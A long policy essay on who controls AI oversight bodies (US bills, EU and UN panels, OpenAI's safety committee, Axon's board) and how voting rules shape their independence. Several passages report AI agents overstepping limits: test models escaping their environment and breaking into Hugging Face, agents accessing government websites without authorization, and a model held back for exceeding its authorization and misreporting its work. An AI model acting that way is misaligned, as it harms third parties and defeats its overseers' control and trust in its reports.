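Under the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that refused to comply. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the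 three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, reversing the default at the FTC. An official could harm a company by leaving its application unanswered, but would have to approve the model to help it. How much harm an official could do by not answering would depend largely on whether the law set a deadline and let the company go to court if the regulator missed it.

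The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would give the government the most control inside the companies. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, the Secretary would hold the strongest power in the bill without the tests and standards that are supposed to guide its use.

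A single official can act and change course faster than a commission. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of that month but reserved the right to reconsider. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties asked about the legal basis for the controls and that a legal technology firm sued.

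The Rytr order, by comparison, required a vote, drew published dissents and lasted a year. The export controls needed no commissioner's approval, and no commissioner could publish a dissent. That speed would be valuable if a model were about to cause a disaster, but it also means that a company's fate can depend on a disagreement between a few people in the administration, which outsiders may never hear about.

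### Who checks the Secretary

Testers could restrain the Secretary by producing evidence that is hard to ignore. A favourable report would help a company challenge a block in court, and a damning one would embarrass a Secretary who did nothing. How well they can do this therefore depends on who controls them.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the independent testing organisations. That person would in effect be the appointing authority for all of them, and would presumably also serve at the President's pleasure. Developers could gain influence too if they chose and paid their own testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praised its "competitive market of independent verifiers", as quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases. Competition may improve the quality of testing, but it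 can also reward organisations that rarely find problems. This kind of selection already favours the industry in disputes between American investors and their brokers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would address the risk by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, report each year on whether the testers remained independent of the industry.

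The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government rather than depend on developers for business. Civil service law protects most federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, but Gorsuch noted that presidents can exempt posts they class as confidential or policy-making, and that a 2026 rule had opened tens of thousands more posts to this exemption. A government evaluator working inside a company might therefore face pressure from the White House, whereas an independent organisation would face it from its clients. The choice between the bills depends partly on which kind of pressure seems more dangerous.

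The White House has considered another arrangement. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration might create a watchdog for AI models modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That authority is a private body that has its own board and polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. A similar watchdog for AI would bring back a board with several members and give the industry a say in the watchdog's work.

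Courts are the check a president controls least, because federal judges hold office for life. Most agency orders can be challenged in court, so a company could presumably sue after the Secretary blocked its model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove to a judge that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping it.

The order matters because lawsuits take time. If the Secretary acts first, the model normally stays off the market while the court considers the case. If the court must act first, the model stays available until the government has won. Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and they have a good argument when a model really is dangerous. "Imminent" is a demanding test for a technology whose risks are hard to measure, and the evidence may come only after the harm. But the draft also protects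 against a government that blocks a model for political reasons, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon.

None of the four proposals would help much if the President sided with the company. A Secretary who did not want to stop a model could decline to use the power or never ask the court, and under the MONITOR Act, officials could approve the model. The states may then be the most important check. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the package behind the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. A president cannot dismiss a state's governor or attorney general, so leaving state laws in place gives some power over the same companies to officials who are elected or appointed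 by someone else.

### Panels that many governments appoint

The European Union and the United Nations have spread the choice of members more widely. The EU's AI Act creates two bodies. One of them, the AI Board, has one representative from each of the 27 member states, who serves a three-year term that can be renewed once. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy watchdog, attends as an observer. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, also attends, and neither can vote.

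No government can change more than one of the 27 votes. If the Board decided by simple majority, each representative would have a Banzhaf measure of about 0.155. Replacing one representative could move the median by at most one place, so a government that wanted a different result would have to persuade others. The Board needs two-thirds of its representatives, or 18 votes, to adopt its rules of procedure, which include its voting arrangements, so any ten governments can block a change.

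The European Commission selects all the members of the Scientific Panel, up to 60 experts who come from many countries and must be independent of AI developers. Nationality quotas prevent one country from dominating the panel, but the Commission could still favor experts who share its view of the risks.

The panel's main power under the AI Act is to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at European level or is capable enough for the Act's stricter rules. The alert must name the provider's contact point and set out the facts and reasons. The Act leaves the conditions for issuing an alert to a separate regulation.

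The alert goes to the AI Office. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may demand documents, test the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the Board has no vote on whether it should. A member who persuades a divided panel to issue one therefore decides only whether the Commission receives a formal warning. The warning still matters, because an official who receives a reasoned alert and does nothing will find it harder to claim ignorance if the model later causes harm. A panel of scientists is also better placed than most to notice a problem that the company has not reported.

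The power to appoint the UN's panel is spread even more widely. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had kept seats empty on its own at the World Trade Organization, but it could not do so here.

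The members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They assess the evidence on AI and publish reports, but do not prescribe policy. The panel cannot demand a company's documents or delay a model, and no government has to follow its findings, so the 117 governments that supported the list of members risked very little.

### Independence at the price of power

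Governments seem most willing to give up control over a body when its decisions cannot bind them. The UN panel is hard for any one government to capture and has no power over companies. The FTC can fine companies or restrict their products, and the US president can now dismiss all its members. In the EU, the Scientific Panel can issue alerts, but the Commission keeps the power to act on them.

American constitutional law now makes this trade between power and independence nearly explicit. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress probably cannot protect the members of a commission from dismissal if they use executive power, which includes enforcing laws against private parties. A body that could block a company's model would almost certainly fall under that rule. But the majority in *Slaughter* left room for bodies that help Congress with its own work, and cited earlier reasoning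 that distinguishes investigating and informing from the power to sue. Congress might therefore be able to create an expert panel that tests AI models and publishes its results, and to protect its members from dismissal, as long as the panel could not give orders.

Such a panel could still have influence. If it reported that a model was dangerous, a Secretary who let the release go ahead would have to defend that choice in public. Its influence would depend on its access to evidence. The UN panel relies on evidence that others are willing to share, while an American panel with a legal right to test models before release could find things that neither the company nor the Secretary wanted to disclose. But that right would have to bind the companies, and the Court has not drawn an exact line between an investigation and executive power.

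A board can be both independent and powerful, as the Federal Reserve is. Its seven governors have 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. When the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, the governors vote alongside five presidents of its regional banks, whom the President of the United States does not appoint. Governments have accepted this for decades partly because they know the risks of letting politicians control interest rates before an election, and partly because investors react within minutes if they suspect interference. AI safety has no equivalent signal. A president who pressed a regulator to approve an unsafe model might see no bad consequences for months, and would get credit for the release in the meantime.

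## What is a board's vote worth if the company can go around it?

A statute gives the Federal Reserve's votes legal force. Boards that companies set up for themselves depend instead on a contract, a resolution or the managers' goodwill, so a member can cast the deciding vote and the company can still do something else. A deciding vote has no effect if the company would do the same thing whatever the board decided.

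### Axon's drone vote

In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board advised against a small pilot of taser-carrying drones for the police, by a reported eight votes to four. No member was pivotal, because if one of the eight had switched sides, the vote would still have been seven to five against. If every member voted by coin toss, each member of a twelve-person board would be pivotal in about 23% of votes. But this board's votes were only advice, and a few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools.

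Schuett and colleagues write that Axon announced its plan for drones in schools without consulting the board. This is compatible with the earlier vote, in which members advised against a police pilot and did not consider the bolder school plan.

Nine of the eleven members then resigned. (Twelve had voted, so one may have left in between.) Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had not. That person may have objected to drones in schools in particular, or to the way Axon had treated the board.

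Axon paused the project within days, so the resignations may have achieved what the vote had not. But the pause and the resignations came almost together, amid wide public criticism, and Axon might have paused anyway. The resignations did make it harder for Axon to ignore the board, because they made the news and the board's private advice had not.

Members can resign in protest only once. Later in 2022 Axon created the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. If Axon returned to the drones, the people who had objected most strongly would no longer be there to advise it. A threat to resign can have more influence than a resignation, but only if the managers hear and believe it before they announce anything.

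Resignation also changes which members matter. A swing member's vote is valuable because it completes a majority, but any member can resign alone. Resignation gives the most influence to members whose departure the public would notice and whom the company would struggle to replace.

### What OpenAI's committee can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May, with Bret Taylor as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman as the other members, to make recommendations to the full board. That September the committee gained the authority to delay a release, but OpenAI said it would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

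OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with two attorneys general are clearer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Members must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

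OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General includes the same power. It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The company's managers cannot lawfully release a model that the committee has halted. But the Foundation's board gave the committee its authority, by a written resolution in September 2024, and a board can usually change authority it has granted. The California agreement requires the Foundation to notify the Attorney General before a material change, but not to get consent. Removing the power to halt releases would probably breach the agreement, and the Attorney General could sue in San Francisco. A smaller change, such as requiring four votes to halt a release, might need only the notice.

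### The releases it is known to have delayed

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would not say in 2025 whether it had ever held up a model. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript in its September update. Kolter said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not resisted.

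This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee's votes have an effect. OpenAI has not disclosed which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, what the company changed or whether the members were unanimous. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

A formal delay presumably needs a majority, but a single member may be able to request information. If managers wait for the final review before launching, and the review can't finish until the request is answered, that member can delay the launch for a while without any allies. Whether a single member can do this at OpenAI depends on committee procedures that are not public.

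In late September 2026, OpenAI publicly held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and accurately telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to worries among the company's researchers. Neither account mentions the committee.

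The committee may have asked for the delay and left the announcement to Jain, or managers may have decided before the question reached the committee. Managers may also have expected the committee to object, in which case its power influenced the decision without a vote. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. It had just disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and its executives were about to meet President Trump. The Astra decision therefore cannot be counted as a third delay by the committee.

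A power over releases also does little to address harm that occurs before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed the testing.

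Employees made those decisions, and it isn't known whether anyone told the committee. Its authority covers safety practices in development as well as releases, so it could have demanded a halt if it had known. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

### Who prepares the evidence

Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so the people who want to launch a model also choose most of what the members learn about it. Those leaders also influence the agenda, which can matter as much as the votes. The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. If managers class a decision as routine engineering, the committee may never consider it.

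Much of the technical judgement happens even earlier. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. Under this policy, an internal advisory group determines whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to overrule the result.

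*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. By both accounts, separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says that they all report to Jain. The committee may therefore learn about catastrophic risk through one executive, who also speaks for the company about its launches.

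Kolter's one other source of information is the company's board. He can attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, plus any further information they get on safety. But he serves part-time while running a university department, and the other members are part-time too. Schuett and colleagues observe that part-time directors who rely on managers for information need an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team.

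There is no public sign that the committee has such help. When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no evidence that the Foundation had anyone working on oversight of the company. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weak evidence about the committee, though it fits the critics' account.

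The California agreement makes this easy to fix. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff of its own, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on any.

### Two votes against two

Neither agreement contains a rule on voting, quorums or ties. The 2024 resolution and the contract that creates the approval right might, but both are unpublished. If OpenAI's documents don't set these rules, Delaware's corporation law makes a majority of a committee's members a quorum and lets a majority of those present decide. On a committee of four, three members would be a quorum, and two of those three could halt a release. A tied motion would fail.

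From September 2024 until Paul Christiano joined two years later, the committee apparently had four members. If two had wanted to release a model and two had wanted to hold it back, the vote would have tied, and what happened to the model would have depended on which motion failed.

| Question put to the four members | Result of a two-two split | Chance of release if all four vote by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
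| Do we approve the release? | The company must hold the model back | 31% |
| Do we halt the release? | The company can release the model | 69% |

The members' views are the same in both rows. Four people can vote in 16 ways. At least three members favour release in five of these, at least three oppose it in another five, and the remaining six are ties. The default decides the ties, or 37.5% of the total. Each member also has a 37.5% chance of being pivotal. A default therefore has the same effect as a fifth member who always votes the same way.

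The California agreement contains both a right of approval and a power to halt, so it does not settle whether a release can go ahead if the committee does not act. Kolter's description of formally requesting a delay fits a power to halt. So does the word "effective", if it means that the committee approves a release by not objecting to it. But his mention of a final review suggests that managers wait for the committee to finish. Most likely, a model waits while the review is open and is then released unless a majority objects. If so, the company can release a model when the committee deadlocks at the end of its review, but only the unpublished contract could confirm that.

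### What the fifth member changed

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the committee an odd number of members, assuming the other four have stayed. If all five vote, there can be no tie, so the wording of the motion no longer matters. On the coin-toss assumption, the chance of release is 50% under either rule. Each earlier member's chance of being pivotal is still 37.5%, so Christiano's vote removes the influence of the default without reducing that of his colleagues. If one member is absent, a tie is possible and the default matters again.

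His arrival also matters because, as O'Brien reported in 2025, every committee member except Kolter was also a director of the for-profit company. The company's charter requires them to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and they must take yearly training on their duties to each board. Even so, a director who has backed a launch schedule on one board may find it awkward to block the launch on the other.

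Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If he and Kolter both want to stop a release, the number of allies they need among the three members who are on both boards depends on what happens by default.

| Committee | Allies needed if it must vote to halt a release | Allies needed if it must approve a release |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, with Kolter alone opposed | Two of three | One of three |
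| Five members, with Kolter and Christiano opposed | One of three | One of three |

Christiano's appointment made it considerably easier to stop a release if releases go ahead by default. If they need approval, the appointment did not change how many allies Kolter needs besides Christiano, because he and one colleague could already block a release with a tie. Under both rules, a director of the company now casts the deciding vote whenever Kolter and Christiano agree.

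Christiano's views suggest that he will often be at the cautious end. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, but that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's own practices. A committee of four has no single median member, and adding a cautious fifth makes the more cautious of the two middle members the median.

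He may influence his colleagues more through his expertise than his vote. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he has since evaluated models for the US government. He can question the company's test results in a way that a lawyer or a general probably cannot. He has kept his government post, but will recuse himself there from anything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

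Christiano's appointment also appears to satisfy a Delaware condition, which required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined in July, took seats on both boards, so they do not count toward the two. Not For Private Gain pointed out that their companies are significant OpenAI customers. California's wording is narrower, because it asks for a "current" director, and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed. A strict reading would require one of the directors from 2025 to give up a seat on the company's board.

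### A panel that might never meet

The panel of experts in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have been harder to overrule than Axon's board, but easier to avoid. Microsoft's earlier licence did not extend past AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified OpenAI's declaration of AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*.

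The panel's ruling still had large financial consequences. According to the companies' announcement, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

A deadlock or delay would therefore have favoured Microsoft. If the panel had split evenly or never met, the declaration would have remained unverified and the payments would have continued. Only OpenAI could start the process.

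That makes the choice of members more important than the voting rule. TechRadar's list of open questions included who would choose the panel and how it would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves but had not named any members, set criteria or defined AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella made clear that they did not share a definition.

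If both companies had to agree on every member, Microsoft could have delayed a ruling by rejecting candidates, much as the United States stopped appeals at the World Trade Organization. If each company named one expert and those two chose a third, as in investment arbitration, the third would probably have had the deciding vote. If OpenAI chose every member, the panel would have been a weak check on its declaration. Without an agreed definition of AGI, the experts would also have had to decide what the term meant before deciding whether OpenAI had built it.

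The default after a deadlock differs across the three bodies, and so does the way around each of them.

| Body | What happens if it deadlocks | How a company could go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board | Axon proceeds, as it also can after a clear vote against | Ignore the advice or don't ask for it |
| OpenAI's committee, if it must vote to halt | The release goes ahead | Keep a question off the agenda or limit the evidence |
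| OpenAI's committee, if it must approve | The release waits | Class the decision as outside safety and security |
| The AGI panel (2025 terms) | The declaration is unverified and Microsoft's rights continue | Never declare AGI, or change the contract |

Meta has to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, so it can't take the first of these routes, but it can still decline to renew the board's funding.

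It is unclear whether the AGI clause still stands at the end of 2026. It was a term in a private contract, and OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite it without asking the panel, the attorneys general or anybody else, as they did with the earlier version. The question could soon matter, because Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If the clause is gone, so is the only outside check the two companies had announced on a claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

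## Which design choices make a board's decisions more independent?

A board decides independently if its members would vote the same way no matter who chose them, paid them or could dismiss them. Better rules do little for a board that the company can ignore, but where a board's decision counts, the rules affect whose judgement it reflects.

Research on AI boards mostly describes design options. Schuett and colleagues list the choices open to a company that wants an ethics board and conclude that no single design suits every company. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, eight of whom described an internal review board. Neither study measured how a rule changes decisions. The evidence on that question comes from American agencies,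 drug approval and auditing.

### How quickly one authority can fill the seats

Suppose one of a board's five seats falls vacant each year, and a single authority fills every vacancy. The members it did not appoint are equally likely to vote either way. The table shows how often the authority gets the decision it wants as the number of its appointees grows.

| Seats the authority has filled | Appointees always side with it | Appointees side with it four times in five |
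|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 69% | 61% |
| Two | 88% | 73% |
| Three | 100% | 82% |
| Four | 100% | 90% |
| Five | 100% | 94% |

If the appointees are completely loyal, the third appointment gives the authority control. If they are only fairly loyal, its influence grows more evenly, and no single appointment gives it control. Longer terms slow both processes. With ten-year terms, a seat falls vacant every two years, so the third appointment comes after about six years, when a president or chief executive may have left.

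Staggered terms offer no protection if the authority can remove members at will, because it can dismiss its opponents on the first day.

An authority that may fill only two of a board's five seats can't appoint a majority, but it can still win most votes. If its two appointees always vote as it wishes and the other three members vote at random, it needs only one of the three and wins 88% of the time. If an opposing authority fills two of the remaining seats, the first authority wins only half the time, and the fifth member decides every disputed vote. A cap therefore works best when people with different interests fill the other seats.

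A board member who serves a single, non-renewable term has no reason to please whoever decides on renewals. The wish to be reappointed seemed to influence some American state judges, and the European Court of Human Rights has replaced its judges' renewable terms with a single term of nine years. The drawback of single terms is that nobody can reward a good member or drop a mediocre one when the term ends. Members may also start to think about their next employer, so a company's board would need a rule against members taking a job at the company soon after they leave.

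A long term can weaken independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on auditors, including an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Forcing auditors to rotate has had mixed results, because a newcomer has fewer ties to the client but also knows less about it. One study found little benefit from replacing the lead partner on a company's audit, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change.

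AI boards face the same conflict between independence and expertise, perhaps more sharply, because a new member has to learn how the company tests its models while the models keep changing. Staggered terms help too. If one seat in five changes each year, the other four members always have some experience of the company.

### Seats for the other side

For more than half of US multi-member federal agencies, the law allows no more than a bare majority from one party. Critics long suspected that presidents got around this by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. For example, James Quello, a Democrat whom President Nixon appointed to the Federal Communications Commission, had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

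Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, studied 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated appointees' views from their donations to political candidates. When presidents had to appoint someone from outside their own party, they generally chose people with opposing views. The requirement had a modest effect until the early 1990s and a stronger one from the middle of that decade. The Republicans whom Presidents Clinton and Obama appointed tended to be quite conservative, and the Democrats whom George W. Bush appointed tended to be quite liberal.

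Donations are imperfect evidence, because someone who wants a post may give money to look loyal. But a third of the Federal Communications Commission's appointees had given to candidates of both parties, which suggests they weren't giving to look loyal to one party.

Feinstein and Hemel think presidents had to choose opponents because the parties changed. As liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rare, presidents had fewer friendly candidates to choose from in the other party. The Senate does not seem to have forced these choices, because the gap was no wider when the other party controlled it.

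A balance rule works when the label it uses predicts a person's views. Party membership probably doesn't predict much about how someone weighs an uncertain risk from an AI model, so copying a party-balance rule may not help an AI company. The company could reserve two seats for safety experts instead, but safety experts disagree widely, and managers could look for two who share their outlook, much as presidents once found congenial members of the other party. Managers would find this harder if an outside body filled those seats.

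Limits on how many members can come from one party also require someone to check whether members who call themselves independent really are. In 2003 and 2004 two Republicans on the US Commission on Civil Rights changed their registration to independent, and President Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then current or recent Republicans, although the law allowed only four from one party. The Justice Department's lawyers accepted this, reasoning that only the other members' registration at the time of an appointment mattered. Such manoeuvres were unusual elsewhere. At the 23 agencies, only seven of the 216 appointments that had to go to someone outside the president's party went to independents.

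Party limits also speed up a change of control. If the previous authority filled all five seats with its own supporters, its successor needs three appointments for a majority. If a party limit had restricted the predecessor to three seats and the successor's party already held the other two, the successor would need to replace only one of the three. That takes 1.5 appointments on average if the seats expire in random order. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that effective party limits are less threatening to a sitting president than critics assume. The limits also give each new president earlier influence over a board that was meant to be hard to take over.

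Members from the opposing party may not always act as opponents. Feinstein and Hemel cite research by Lee Epstein and Eric Posner showing that Supreme Court justices are more likely to support the government while the president who appointed them is in office. A Republican appointed by a Democratic president might feel similar gratitude toward that president.

A limit on one party's seats also does not require anyone to fill the rest. Feinstein and Hemel warned that a president could appoint allies quickly and stall on the other seats. In his first term, President Trump nominated Richard Glick, a lawyer for Senate Democrats, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Feinstein and Hemel's *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* contrasted Glick with Trump's typical nominees. In his second term, Trump dismissed both Democrats at the FTC, and since the *Slaughter*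 ruling a party limit cannot prevent such dismissals.

### A member both sides must accept

A board split evenly between two sides needs someone to break ties. In 2018 North Carolina's state elections board, which can approve early-voting sites and penalise campaigns, had four Democrats, four Republicans and a ninth member registered with neither party. The eight party members had to agree on two nominees for the ninth seat, and the governor, the Democrat Roy Cooper, chose between them.

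The Associated Press reported that the eight members split four to four several times at their first meeting, over other pairs of nominees and over whether to wait a week. They then agreed unanimously on Damon Circosta, who ran a nonprofit foundation, and Burley Mitchell, a former chief justice of the state, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *State Board Selects Nominees for Final Board Seat* (2018). Cooper appointed Circosta the same day. The state Republican Party had already called Circosta a "far-left liberal activist", although he had worked for the Republican senator John McCain as well as for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

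The governor's final choice gave the Democrats an advantage. Republicans should expect a Democratic governor to pick whichever of the two names Democrats prefer, so in effect they had agreed to that person alone. Drawing one of the two names by lot would have removed the advantage, as would requiring the eight to agree on a single person.

Joint selection may still favour people without a partisan reputation, since arbitrators who have dissented become tribunal presidents less often.

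Cooper sued because, he argued, the law prevented him from ensuring that a majority of the board shared his views. The law was designed to do this. Before that November's election, a three-judge panel ruled two to one that the legislature had gone too far in limiting his authority over the board, according to Chapelboro's *Judges Rule North Carolina Elections Board Unconstitutional*. The case shows how insulating a board can conflict with accountability, since voters had elected Cooper. The legislators who wanted to insulate the board from him belonged to the other party.

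The board dissolved in December 2018, during an investigation into ballot fraud in a congressional election. Cooper wanted to appoint an interim board, but the state's Republican leader said the four Republican members would refuse to serve on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Carolina governor reshapes election board amid ballot fraud investigation* (2018). The arrangement had lasted only nine months, too short to judge whether a jointly chosen member would be neutral.

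An AI company could use the same method by filling two seats itself, letting an outside body fill two, and requiring those four members to agree on a fifth. The rules would need a fallback in case they could not agree. If releases go ahead unless the board votes to stop them, the company gains from an empty fifth seat, and its two appointees have little reason to compromise. A deadline after which somebody neither side controls fills the seat would remove that advantage.

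### How many members, and how many votes

Schuett and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest could have an outsized effect on a small board. Adding members reduces the effect of one conflicted member, but by less as the board grows. If one member always sides with the company and the others vote by coin toss, the company wins 75% of votes on a board of three, 69% on a board of five, 64% on a board of nine and 59% on a board of 21.

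Larger boards also make it harder to find enough qualified people and to have a proper discussion. Two of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said boards of 12 or more members handed their reviews to subcommittees of three or four. A small group then still makes the decision, unless the full board can overturn it, as Meta's Oversight Board can in standard cases.

A stand-in who votes whenever a member has a conflict of interest would keep the number of votes odd and prevent ties cheaply.

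Requiring more than a simple majority can make a board harder or easier to capture, depending on which decision needs the extra votes. The table assumes a five-member board and a company that wants to release its models. In the last two columns, no member is captured, but each has an independent one-in-five chance of misjudging a model.

| Rule | Loyal members who can guarantee a release | Safe models the board holds back | Dangerous models it lets through |
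|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed to stop a release | Two | 1% | 26% |
| Simple majority | Three | 6% | 6% |
| Four votes needed to approve a release | Four | 26% | 1% |

If the company filled one seat a year, it could guarantee its releases after two years under the top rule and after four under the bottom one. Under the bottom rule, though, the board would wrongly hold back about a quarter of safe models. A company could reduce that share by requiring four approvals only for models with dangerous capabilities. Real boards would do worse than the last two columns suggest, because members who rely on the same staff tend to make the same mistakes.

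A rule requiring a fixed number of votes can also become stricter by accident if a board has fewer members than planned. In 2017, North Carolina changed its county elections boards to have four members and require three votes to act. A court order blocked the new appointments, so the old three-member boards stayed on and could act only if all three members agreed, according to the University of North Carolina's School of Government. The state board had no appointed members for 288 days, and judges heard election cases in its place, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2018).

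Few of the boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews counted votes. Three had no power to decide anything. The two in finance worked by consensus, one health board decided by majority and another by unanimity, and on a third health board the co-chairs decided. Consensus differs from unanimity because somebody, usually the chair, has to judge when the board has reached it and can overlook a mild objection. A formal vote makes such an objection visible.

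### Voting at the same moment

How members vote can matter as much as how many votes they need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until August 1, 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they went. Since then they have voted at the same time by pressing buttons and explained their votes after the count.

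The FDA switched its advisory committees from sequential to simultaneous voting because it worried that members were following those who voted before them. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) uses the switch to estimate how often that happened. It estimates that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panelists did so in 9% of sequential votes. That is about one vote per question on a committee of 11.

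*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, in which committees voted on 1,091 questions. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the change, and 26% were afterwards. After adjusting for the type of product, the make-up of the committee and other differences, the estimated fall was smaller, from about 45% to 32%.

Its main argument is that the discussion changed too. A member who will hear other people's votes before casting one can stay quiet and still learn from them. When everyone votes at once, members have to find out beforehand what their colleagues think. After 2007, members shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. The discussions covered a wider range of topics, measured by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning. This accounted for about half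 of the fall in unanimity.

The later recommendations also seem to have been better. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% from before the change later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% from after it. Those percentages represent only six and five drugs, so chance could explain the gap. The gap was much larger for serious new warnings, which 14 of 43 drugs from before the change later received, compared with six of 68 from after it. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become stricter.

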